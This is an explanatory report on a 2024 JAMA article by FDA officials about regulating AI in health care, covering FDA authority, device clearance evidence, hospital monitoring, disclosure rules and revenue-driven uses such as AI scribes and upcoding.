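# Haider Warraich and coauthors on industry responsibility and financial incentives in health AI

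## The JAMA article, its authors and the limits of FDA authority

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It first approved a device that used artificial intelligence (AI) in 1995. The device, PAPNET, used neural networks to help prevent misdiagnosis of cervical cancer. By 2024 the FDA had authorized almost 1,000 devices with AI, and three of its officials, Haider Warraich, Troy Tazbaz and Robert Califf, wrote an article on how regulation would have to adapt.

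*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine* appeared in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, online on 15 October 2024 and in print on 21 January 2025. The article, a Special Communication, reviews the FDA's history with AI and then presents ten considerations for regulators. *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*, a news report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, lists them as global regulation, the pace of change, flexible approaches, AI in the development of medical products, preparation for unknowns, life cycle management (evaluating a product from design through years of use), the responsibilities of regulated industries, robust supply chains, ideas from start-ups and academia, and health outcomes ahead of financial returns.

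Warraich and coauthors argue that developers and health systems (the organisations that run hospitals and clinics) share responsibility with the FDA for keeping AI safe. They warn that AI tuned for financial return can fail patients. They also want regulators to balance the needs of large technology firms against those of start-ups and academic developers.

The JAMA article has no legal force. Congress writes device law, and the FDA issues regulations under it. Guidance documents, which explain how the agency reads the law, rank below both. Even guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities, according to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. A journal article by three officials has less authority than guidance.

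The article carried weight because of the posts its authors held at the FDA, which Knobbe Martens, another law firm, recorded at the time. Califf had been commissioner since February 2022. Tazbaz, a former executive of the software company Oracle, directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence, the software and AI unit in the FDA's device center. Warraich, a cardiologist, had joined in September 2023 as senior clinical advisor for chronic disease. He left soon after the article came out. ARPA-H's *Haider Warraich*, his staff profile at that federal health research agency, dates his arrival as a program manager to December 2024, a month before the article appeared in print. Califf and Tazbaz no longer hold their posts either. An August 2026 press release from the FDA (2026) names Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner and Rick Abramson as director of the digital health center. The article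 is therefore good evidence of what these leaders thought in 2024, but much weaker evidence of current FDA policy.

### Which software is a medical device

The FDA's authority over AI in medicine is limited to medical devices. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the October 2025 report by Angus, Khera and colleagues on a JAMA meeting about medical AI, defines a device as a technology used to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent a disease or condition, whether the user is a clinician or a consumer. An AI-enabled medical device is one that uses AI to do this. Because the FDA's authority depends on what the software does, the agency might regulate one product but not another that runs on the same model.

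Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The act took several kinds of software out of the device category:

- administrative support, such as scheduling and billing;
- general wellness products, which encourage a healthy lifestyle without any link to diagnosing or treating disease;
- some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians about a patient;
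- a number of functions for managing data and electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which a health system keeps its patient files.

Only the decision support exclusion needs much interpretation. Software must meet four statutory criteria to qualify, and two of them decide most cases. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm memo, explains that one criterion disqualifies any program that acquires, processes or analyzes a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the wording of the other, which requires the software to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

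An algorithm that looks for signs of stroke on a brain scan analyzes a medical image, so it fails the image criterion even if the basis for its results is clearly explained. It is therefore a device, and its sponsor (the company or institution that submits it and is responsible for it) needs FDA authorization before selling it.

AI scribes are harder to classify. They listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note, and some draft the bill as well. This looks like record-keeping, and the FDA noted in a 2026 discussion paper that documentation agents may not be device functions, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). But Angus and colleagues describe scribes that also offer possible diagnoses or treatment recommendations for the clinician to verify. A scribe with that feature switched on must meet the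 decision support criteria to stay outside the FDA's authority, and it probably doesn't meet them if the doctor cannot see why it proposed a diagnosis. The same product can therefore fall inside or outside that authority depending on which features the customer has bought.

A billing optimizer reads EHR data to choose the codes that a health system sends to insurers. Because billing is administrative support, the act clearly excludes this software, regardless of its effects on patients.

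The exclusions depend on a tool's purpose and take little account of its risks. Angus and colleagues give the example of software that schedules operating rooms. It could speed up or delay time-sensitive surgery, yet a hospital can adopt it without evaluation or regulatory review. Other agencies cover parts of the gap. The federal health IT office runs a voluntary certification program for EHR software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the largest public insurance programs, has rules for software that handles prior authorization (a payer's requirement that it approve a treatment in advance), but they apply only to the organisations it regulates. The Federal Trade Commission polices wellness apps for privacy, security and false advertising. None of this oversight includes checking whether patients end up healthier.

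The JAMA article discusses "financial optimization", the use of AI to raise revenue or cut costs, but Congress had given the FDA no authority over many of the tools that best fit the phrase. The agency also lacked authority over much of what the article says about health systems, because it regulates products and their makers. The officials who wrote the article could make arguments about these subjects but could not order anyone to act on them.

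### What FDA clearance proves

Even for products the FDA regulates, authorization shows less than most patients would guess. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The sponsor picks a similar product already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. This means that the new device has the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that 96.7 percent of the AI devices on the FDA's list in October 2023 had 510(k) clearance. Another 2.9 percent went through De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate. The remaining 0.4 percent went through premarket approval, a more demanding route for high-risk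 products that typically requires independent clinical evidence.

Comparing a device with an older product reveals little about whether patients live longer or stay out of hospital, and as Angus and colleagues point out, clearance does not necessarily require a sponsor to show better clinical outcomes. Sponsors seldom do so, according to Lunde (2026), who in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed for studies of every AI device with FDA clearance or approval up to 5 December 2025. The search linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes that patients would care about, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

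The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a search of this kind can miss a trial whose registration does not name the commercial product. But it would have to miss a great many trials to change the conclusion. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber can be useful if it measures accurately, even without a mortality trial, and this is a fair defence of the system. The defence is weaker for software that steers treatment, and it does not help a hospital decide whether a tool is worth buying.

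### How many devices there are

The article's abstract gives the number of authorized AI devices as "almost 1000". This is consistent with the FDA's public list at the time, which had 950 devices according to *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. IntuitionLabs reports that the update of 4 September 2026 brought the list to 1,614 entries, with the most recent decision dated 29 June 2026.

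Subtracting the 950 count from the September 2026 total slightly overstates the growth, because the FDA adds older devices to the list retroactively. The September 2026 version contains 996 decisions from before 7 August 2024, the date of the 950 count. Measured from that baseline, the total rose by about 62 percent in just under two years. The FDA authorized 226 devices in 2023, 235 in 2024, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. About three quarters are in radiology.

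The FDA warns that its list of AI-enabled devices is not comprehensive. Staff build it by searching authorization summaries and product codes for AI-related terms, so it can miss a device whose summary never mentions AI. It also excludes, by design, every tool that is not a medical device. A hospital might run dozens of AI products for notes, scheduling and billing, none of which appear on the list.

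### What has changed since the article

When Warraich and his coauthors wrote their JAMA article, the FDA's interpretation of the decision support exclusion was set out in guidance from September 2022. RAPS calls the guidance controversial, and an industry group had petitioned the agency to withdraw it. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and so held back useful software.

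The FDA replaced that document on 6 January 2026. In the main concession, the agency will now ease its enforcement of device requirements for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). On the same day it loosened its policy on wellness products, including some that measure things like blood glucose. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI.

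Guidance can change how the FDA interprets the statute and which violations it pursues, but only Congress can change the statute's criteria. Software that analyzes medical images still counts as a device, as it did in 2022. However, the changes have all loosened FDA oversight. More software can now reach clinicians without FDA review, which leaves more of the checking to the companies that sell it and the hospitals that use it.

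In 2024, Warraich and his coauthors wrote that the FDA had authorized no device using generative AI, the class of models that produce text or images. This class includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether the statement is still true depends on how one classifies UpDoc, a diabetes app.

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc's maker announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' post *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's records describe a more modest product. In its clearance letter of 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) treated UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including starting doses, limits and the rule for adjusting them. The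 patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. The software then computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings.

FDA's review, the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, requires that later updates keep the dosing logic deterministic and never mentions a language model. Its "Clinical Studies" entry is "Not applicable", although the company did submit software tests and usability studies with patients and clinicians. A randomized trial at Stanford had tested a voice-based AI for insulin management. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies that trial as the product's clinical origin, but the clearance did not rely on it.

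The government does not seem to regard UpDoc as a generative AI device. Some time after August 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized one. This is consistent with UpDoc's clearance if the language model only carries on the conversation and a fixed algorithm picks the dose. On the evidence so far, the FDA has cleared a device with a chatbot interface but not one in which a language model makes the medical recommendation.

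Patients may still encounter such products through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. For the longer term, the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. The paper suggests testing these devices roughly as medicine tests doctors, starting with benchmark examinations, followed by confirmation in clinical settings and monitoring in use. It also considers accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if it is monitored more closely afterwards. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October the FDA put AI guidance among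 its device priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

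## Who keeps medical AI safe after it is sold

Reviewing medical AI less strictly before sale works only if someone monitors it more closely afterwards. Warraich and his coauthors had already concluded in 2024 that the FDA could not do this monitoring alone.

### The argument for sharing the work

In a passage of the JAMA article quoted by MedTech Dive, Warraich and his coauthors say that regulation of AI "begins with responsible conduct and quality management by sponsors", the companies that sell it. The same is true of any medical device. But a drug or a conventional device is largely the same product wherever a hospital uses it, while an AI model may perform differently at each site. They therefore want health systems to evaluate each model on site, and to keep evaluating it. They think this may take an information system "much like that monitoring a patient in the intensive care unit",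 as RAPS reports.

Repeating such tests for every tool at every hospital would be an enormous job. Warraich and coauthors write that the effort "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme", so companies and health systems would have to take on much of it, though they admit that "neither the development community nor the clinical community is fully equipped" for repeated local assessment. They want industry, academia and the FDA to develop the missing assessment tools together. For large language models in particular, they prefer better assessment tools to making each clinician check the output.

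Califf told NPR in November 2024 that the FDA "couldn't possibly hire enough people" to regulate the whole field by itself (transcript in KBIA's *AI has been used in healthcare for decades now*). The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device after sale, but the agency has described this authority as limited and says it lacks the resources to use it much more, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a policy paper from the think tank Paragon Health Institute. The JAMA paper says that new regulatory pathways for software might need new powers from Congress.

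Califf used food safety as a model for sharing the work. In an interview for HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight* (2024), he said farms must follow FDA protocols between inspections, which may come only once in five years. Health systems would likewise keep validating their algorithms without an inspector present.

The comparison between farms and hospitals is weaker than it sounds. Farmers have a written protocol to follow and know that an inspector with legal powers will eventually come, but the FDA has no such power over a hospital that buys an AI tool. The closest equivalent of the farm is the sponsor, which the FDA can already inspect. Califf wanted to extend the duty to customers as well, but he could only try to persuade them.

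### Why a tool can fail at a new hospital

Drift is a change in a tool's performance after release, caused by changes in the tool, the patients or the data. Califf told HealthExec that AI, especially generative AI, changes once it is in use. Most of the imaging software on the FDA's list does not change this way. HealthExec notes that a cleared algorithm must stay locked in the configuration the FDA reviewed, yet some locked algorithms have drifted.

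Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees clinical AI at the company Radiology Partners, told HealthExec that when a center buys a new scanner, upgrades a scanner's software or adopts a different imaging protocol, its images can stop resembling the ones used to train the model. She said that some of these technical changes may matter more than differences in race and ethnicity among a hospital's patients. The developer of a fixed algorithm may have no way of noticing such changes at a hospital. Health systems have the data that would show the problem, which is probably the best reason to involve them in monitoring.

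A tool can also fall short of expectations on its first day, before any drift. For example, a hypothetical alert for a dangerous condition has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90 percent, meaning it does not flag 90 of every 100 patients who don't have the condition. Two hospitals install the alert: Hospital A, where 10 percent of patients have the condition, and Hospital B, where 2 percent do.

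| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts, per 1,000 | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Patients needed to check sensitivity | 2,460 | 12,300 |

The software has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, but nearly half of its alerts are correct at Hospital A, compared with about one in seven at Hospital B. Nurses at Hospital B might reasonably start to ignore the alerts. A sponsor could report both accuracy figures truthfully and still leave Hospital B with a tool of little use.

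The last row of the table shows how many patients a hospital must include to test whether the 80 percent figure holds locally. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80 percent to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95 percent confidence, a hospital needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 patients who have the condition. Hospital A will find that many among 2,460 patients, and Hospital B among 12,300. If the alert screens 5,000 patients a year at Hospital B, one estimate takes about two and a half years, by which time the vendor may have replaced the software. Checking for bias takes longer, because the hospital needs 246 cases from each group of patients.

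Someone must also establish which patients had the condition, including those the alert missed. Reviewing only the flagged patients is cheaper and shows how many alerts are false, but it cannot reveal missed cases. Califf similarly told HealthExec that continuous validation needs comprehensive follow-up data on the relevant population, and that separate institutions hold American health data and are reluctant to share it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he found it quicker to get data on vaccine effectiveness by calling Israel, which has centralized records, than by assembling it from the US states.

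Unlike in the example, a real tool's sensitivity and specificity can also fall at a new site. Paragon Health Institute cites a 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study found the model's accuracy "substantially worse than the performance reported by its developer". In a 2025 letter to the White House science office, AI leaders at UC San Diego Health and UCSF Health describe a sepsis model that performed poorly at several health systems because it used orders for intravenous antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so the alert adds little.

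The same letter reports that a different sepsis model at UC San Diego Health cut deaths from sepsis by 17 percent, or about 50 deaths a year. The authors say that dozens of sepsis models are on the market and health systems have no way to compare basic facts about them, such as which predictors each one uses.

### How many hospitals check

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey and published the results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65 percent used predictive models, according to the university's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias.

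Hospitals with more money were more likely to have models and to evaluate them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own models. The last finding makes sense because building and testing a model take similar skills. Nearly four in five hospitals with models used some from their EHR developer, and 24 percent used nothing else. Poorer hospitals are the least able to check whether these models suit their patients, and Nong worries that they buy them "off the shelf" even though the developer may have designed them for very different patients.

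Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to report local evaluation than those that used models for outpatient follow-up or to automate billing. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may wrongly think of administrative software as low-risk.

The survey results and Califf's claim seem to conflict, but both can be right because they describe different tasks. Califf told HealthExec in late 2024 that no health system in the United States could continuously validate a model in the environment where it was being used. He meant ongoing validation with enough follow-up to learn what happened to the patients. A hospital that ran a model once over last year's records could truthfully report in the survey that it had evaluated accuracy. A competent analyst might do that one-time evaluation in a few weeks, but continuous validation requires permanent staff and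 data from other institutions.

Califf's version is still a sweeping judgement and isn't based on a survey. The sepsis result from San Diego suggests that at least one health system can measure the effect of at least one tool rather well. But monitoring dozens of tools is far harder, and the San Diego and San Francisco researchers, who work at two of the better-equipped institutions, agree with the substance of Califf's complaint. They write in their letter that health systems lack both the expertise and the resources to stop AI-related harms from reaching patients.

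The survey data are from 2023 and concern predictive models, so they provide little information about AI scribes and chatbots, which Nong's team planned to study next.

### What developers must tell buyers

A hospital can test a tool more cheaply if it knows how the developer built it. The main federal rule on disclosing this information is HTI-1, issued in 2024 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC's certification program is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC could therefore reach most of the market by changing its certification criteria, which it did in HTI-1.

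Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to give its users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, summarizes them:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and population, with known risks and limits;
- the data behind it, how the developer validated it and how well it performs;
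- the plan for maintaining and monitoring it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. Together the attributes work like a nutrition label, a comparison the California Attorney General (2026) made in a letter to ONC about its plan to abolish them.

On 26 October 2026, ONC released its final HTI-5 rule, a deregulatory rule that removes both the source attributes and the risk management duty. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the source attributes opposed removing them. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the congressional auditor's report on the rule, gives its effective date as 28 December 2026, so the risk management duty stands until then. ONC had also proposed to drop 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

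ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first reason is true but irrelevant because, as some commenters told ONC, the label's real readers were the committees that buy and govern software. The San Diego and San Francisco letter supports this. Its writers had found the attributes helpful in screening models, and they wanted all health AI companies to make the same disclosures, since HTI-1 bound only the vendors of certified records.

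The appeal to the FDA is harder to accept because Congress, in the Cures Act, removed much decision support software from the agency's authority, and those tools have no federal device review to replace the label. ONC has a point about cost, and a hospital can still write the 31 attributes into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large academic center will probably manage that, but a rural hospital that takes whatever comes with its record system has little leverage to insist.

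### Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone accountable

Sharing responsibility for a tool among everyone may mean that nobody takes it. Angus and colleagues came close to this objection in their report on the JAMA meeting, where they found many stakeholders but "no overarching incentive or accountability structure". They report that developers test what the FDA requires or what supports their marketing claims, which need not include the tool's effect on patients' health. Health systems may want to run their own evaluations, but many lack the money or expertise, and a proper study can cost more than developing the tool did. Government grants cover only a fraction of the need.

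Courts have not settled who is liable when a patient sues over care that involved AI. It might be the clinician, the health system or the developer, and Angus and colleagues note that there is little case law on the question. Paragon Health Institute is more hopeful about liability. It argues that manufacturers of opaque AI cannot rely on the learned intermediary rule, which can shield a manufacturer that disclosed the risks to the clinician who chose the product. A clinician who cannot assess how a system behaves can hardly serve as an intermediary. If the courts agree, manufacturers will have a strong motive to monitor their products after sale.

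The other reply is that no single party could keep a model safe alone. The sponsor that built the model cannot see how patients fare at each hospital, and the hospitals that treat them often do not know what is in the model. This is a good argument for cooperation, but it does not settle who must act when the model's performance declines or who pays for the analysts. Shared responsibility needs a written division of labor, and with HTI-5 the federal government is removing one of the few parts of it that existed.

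Two private bodies, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group better known for a disputed plan for assurance laboratories, are developing guidance and a certification process for health systems that use AI responsibly. Angus and colleagues welcome the effort but point out that the monitoring standards proposed up to October 2025 covered safety and compliance with procedures. None included a method for hospitals to determine whether a tool improves patients' health, so a hospital could presumably meet such standards while using a safe, well-documented alert that doesn't help patients.

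Angus and colleagues would also test the tools' effects. A hospital might switch a tool on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare those wards with the ones still waiting. Many companies outside medicine test their software in a similar way, but hospitals rarely do. To pay for the data systems, the report suggests following the federal program that subsidized electronic records. That program spent $35 billion, and adoption passed 97 percent of health systems within a decade. This precedent suggests that hospitals will build infrastructure if someone pays for it, whereas there is less evidence that urging them to do so is enough.

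### Which tools to monitor

Paragon Health Institute accepts that review before sale is not enough for AI, but thinks that monitoring everything would waste money and widen the gap between rich and poor health systems. In its paper, the institute proposes special surveillance only for devices that can produce different outputs from the same input and carry a medium or high risk of harm. Ordinary device safety processes would cover the rest.

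The paper proposes two kinds of checks. For devices that adapt to new data, the manufacturer's original test set would be reused at intervals that lengthen as long as the results stay stable. For devices with built-in randomness, such as those based on large language models, health systems would collect errors and safety events from their records. A shared registry would then compare results across hospitals without exposing individual patients.

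Reusing test data is cheap and would catch a model that has changed, but it would miss the failures described above. The hypothetical alert gives the same answer to the same input at both hospitals, yet it is wrong six times out of seven at Hospital B. A new scanner can also make a model perform worse even if the model passes its original test every time. Unpredictable output causes some failures, but the sepsis models suggest it may not be the main cause.

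The registry is the better idea, and it would help with the shortage of cases at each hospital. Five hospitals like Hospital B could pool 2,460 patients each and reach 246 cases together. But the pooled figure would describe how the tool performs at an average member, and could hide one hospital where it fails. Paragon's authors partly anticipate this by wanting the registry to look for outliers, but a hospital with 49 cases would stand out only if its results were very bad. Automation may eventually make local checks cheaper, and ARPA-H is funding an attempt to automate them.

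Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, has a different complaint, about how much the FDA regulates before sale. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) argues that the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support could turn almost any AI tool inside a record system into a medical device, merely because the tool combines several kinds of data and clinicians may find it convincing. The whole record system could conceivably become a device too. Vendors had long left out useful features to avoid that risk, and Gottlieb expected them to do so again.

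A tool may need to be built into the health record to be useful. Gottlieb cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, but giving them access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He attributes this partly to the chatbot being in a separate window.

The FDA has since replaced the 2022 guidance with a looser version, which answers some of the complaint. The San Diego and San Francisco letter describes a different situation, in which record vendors deployed AI with minimal oversight while start-ups and researchers faced FDA scrutiny for equivalent tools. Both accounts could be accurate if unclear rules led vendors to hold back some features and release others without review.

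Under Gottlieb's proposal, a vendor could sell the tools without premarket review if it met FDA criteria for design and validation. The FDA would then use evidence from actual practice to verify that the tools improve medical decisions. Hospitals would have to supply much of that evidence, but Califf had said three months before the proposal that no hospital could do so.

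## AI tuned for revenue instead of patient health

Monitoring can show whether an AI tool still works as its developer intended, but the developer may have intended it to raise revenue. In their second claim, quoted by RAPS, Warraich and his coauthors write that AI could "create significant harm" if it "focuses on financial return without adequate attention to impact on clinical outcomes". In the abstract of *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, they name developers, payers (the insurers and public programs that pay for care) and health systems as those who might use AI this way. To counter this, they want evaluation and regulation to focus on patients' health outcomes.

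Warraich and coauthors expect financial incentives to conflict with patient health in some areas. AI that benefits patients may reduce jobs and revenue in the health care industry. Many Americans also live where primary care is scarce, and the authors think AI could point to more preventive services that are unprofitable today.

### Why an accuracy test misses the problem

Suppose a health system has 100 places in an outreach program, and two groups of patients could fill them. The numbers are invented.

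| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin per patient | $300 gain | $50 loss |
| Hospital admissions averted per patient | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Margin on 100 places | $30,000 gain | $5,000 loss |
| Admissions averted by 100 places | 1 | 5 |

A tool that ranks patients by expected margin gives every place to Group A, while a version that ranks them by expected admissions averted gives every place to Group B. Both versions may predict their own target perfectly, so both would pass tests for accuracy and drift, and the difference would appear only if someone counted admissions.

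However, counting them would not make the health system switch. Choosing Group B over Group A costs it $35,000 and prevents four more admissions, or $8,750 per admission prevented. A payer that saves more than that on each one could cover the difference and still save money. If no payer offers to, a hospital with thin margins has a strong reason to choose Group A, even if its managers know what patients lose. The outcome-focused evaluation that the JAMA article asks for would expose the problem, but fixing it probably also requires changing how payers pay.

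### An alert that a drug maker paid for

The clearest example of a developer putting revenue first predates today's AI. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a San Francisco electronic health records company, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert as a good return on the opioid maker's investment.

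The civil settlement also covered unproven allegations about thirteen other arrangements for sponsored alerts. The government alleged that drug companies chose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when a doctor would see one, and sometimes wrote the text.

Practice Fusion's alerts used criteria set by people, not modern AI. They are still relevant because they appeared inside the patient record, where a doctor would expect neutral medical information. But the case was unusually easy to prosecute in one respect, because investigators could trace an illegal payment. A developer that trains a model to raise its own customers' revenue needs no outside sponsor, so the Anti-Kickback Statute, which was used against Practice Fusion, probably wouldn't apply. Investigators may also find no written criteria in a trained model.

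### AI scribes and higher bills

Among health systems' tools, AI scribes have attracted the most research on billing. A doctor bills an office visit at a level that reflects its complexity, up to level 5, and higher levels pay more. Coding intensity rises when similar visits are billed at higher levels. A scribe can cause this simply by writing down more of what happened, and some scribes also suggest billing codes.

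Vendors first sold AI scribes as a way to save doctors time. They now also promote them as a source of revenue, according to Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026). *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and the "coding arms race", quotes a July 2025 funding announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare described how its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". These are marketing claims, and checking whether the tools raise revenue requires billing data.

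Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 for six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. The share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, reaching 80 percent at one system. The share for established patients rose by 7 to 12 points.

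The study has no comparison group, and much of its period came before scribes were common. New national rules also took effect in 2021, midway through the study period, basing codes on medical decision-making or total time. Trilliant's own earlier figures suggest that much of the increase would have happened anyway. In physician offices nationwide, the share of the level 4 code for established patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. That is 6.5 points for one code over five years, compared with 7 to 12 points for two codes over six years at the systems with scribes.

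Trilliant thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This argument is weak because companies that face the same incentive can all push bills upwards without coordinating. Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, was more cautious in an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, saying there was no hard evidence yet on whether scribes improve accuracy or overstate complexity. She suspects that doctors used to bill too little. Trilliant's main customers, hospitals and health systems, have an interest in that answer.

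Insurers have the opposite interest. Blue Health Intelligence, a data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, attributed $2.3 billion in extra spending to AI-enabled hospital coding between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2025, according to *Payer study* (2026), an article from the hospital finance association HFMA. The share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13.1 percentage points in 10 percent of hospitals and by 4.2 points in the rest.

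The analysts used rapid growth in coding as a stand-in for AI adoption, according to HLTH (2026). The remaining hospitals are therefore not a real comparison group, because the fastest-growing tenth will always have grown faster than the rest, whether or not they bought any AI. The study shows that something changed quickly at certain hospitals, but the link to AI is an assumption.

This analysis makes a better attempt than Trilliant's to separate fuller records from overbilling. At the fast-growing hospitals, the share of maternity admissions coded with anemia after blood loss rose from 4 to 12.3 percent, while elsewhere it barely moved from 7.9 percent. Transfusions, a common treatment, stayed roughly flat. Shawn Stack of HFMA objects that doctors manage many such cases with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion does not disprove the diagnosis. He is right, but HLTH also reports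 that one Blue Cross plan audited a hospital system with unusually high numbers and found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases coded with this anemia met clinical criteria. That is strong evidence of overbilling at one extreme system. Maternity coding as a whole added about $22 million, or roughly 1 percent of the $2.3 billion.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest study design. It covers 1,565 physicians at UCSF from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. UCSF reports that adopters billed 5.8 percent more work per week, measured in the units Medicare uses to price it. This was worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Adopters also saw 2.8 percent more patients, and insurers did not deny their claims more often.

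Adopters had 2.8 percent more visits, which would have raised billed work by about 2.8 percent if they had billed each visit as before. The rest of the increase, roughly half, came from billing more per visit. That change was small, at 0.04 units per visit according to Digital Health Insights. The steady denial rate suggests that the notes supported the codes, but insurers mostly see the paperwork and not the patient. Holmgren says it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra services and how much from changes in coding. The physicians also volunteered for the scribes and worked for one health system, so other physicians may see different results.

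A larger study supports the finding on visits. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers and linked scribes to 0.49 additional visits a week, according to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026). So some of the new revenue pays for care that patients would otherwise have waited for.

The American Hospital Association calls the claims about AI and coding intensity "unsubstantiated". Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher codes to older and sicker patients, changes in coding rules and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. It cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But the index depends partly on hospitals' own diagnosis codes, so heavier coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. An aging population is also a poor explanation for a jump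 in anemia codes on maternity wards. The association makes a stronger point that insurers have inflated codes too, citing an estimate from Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

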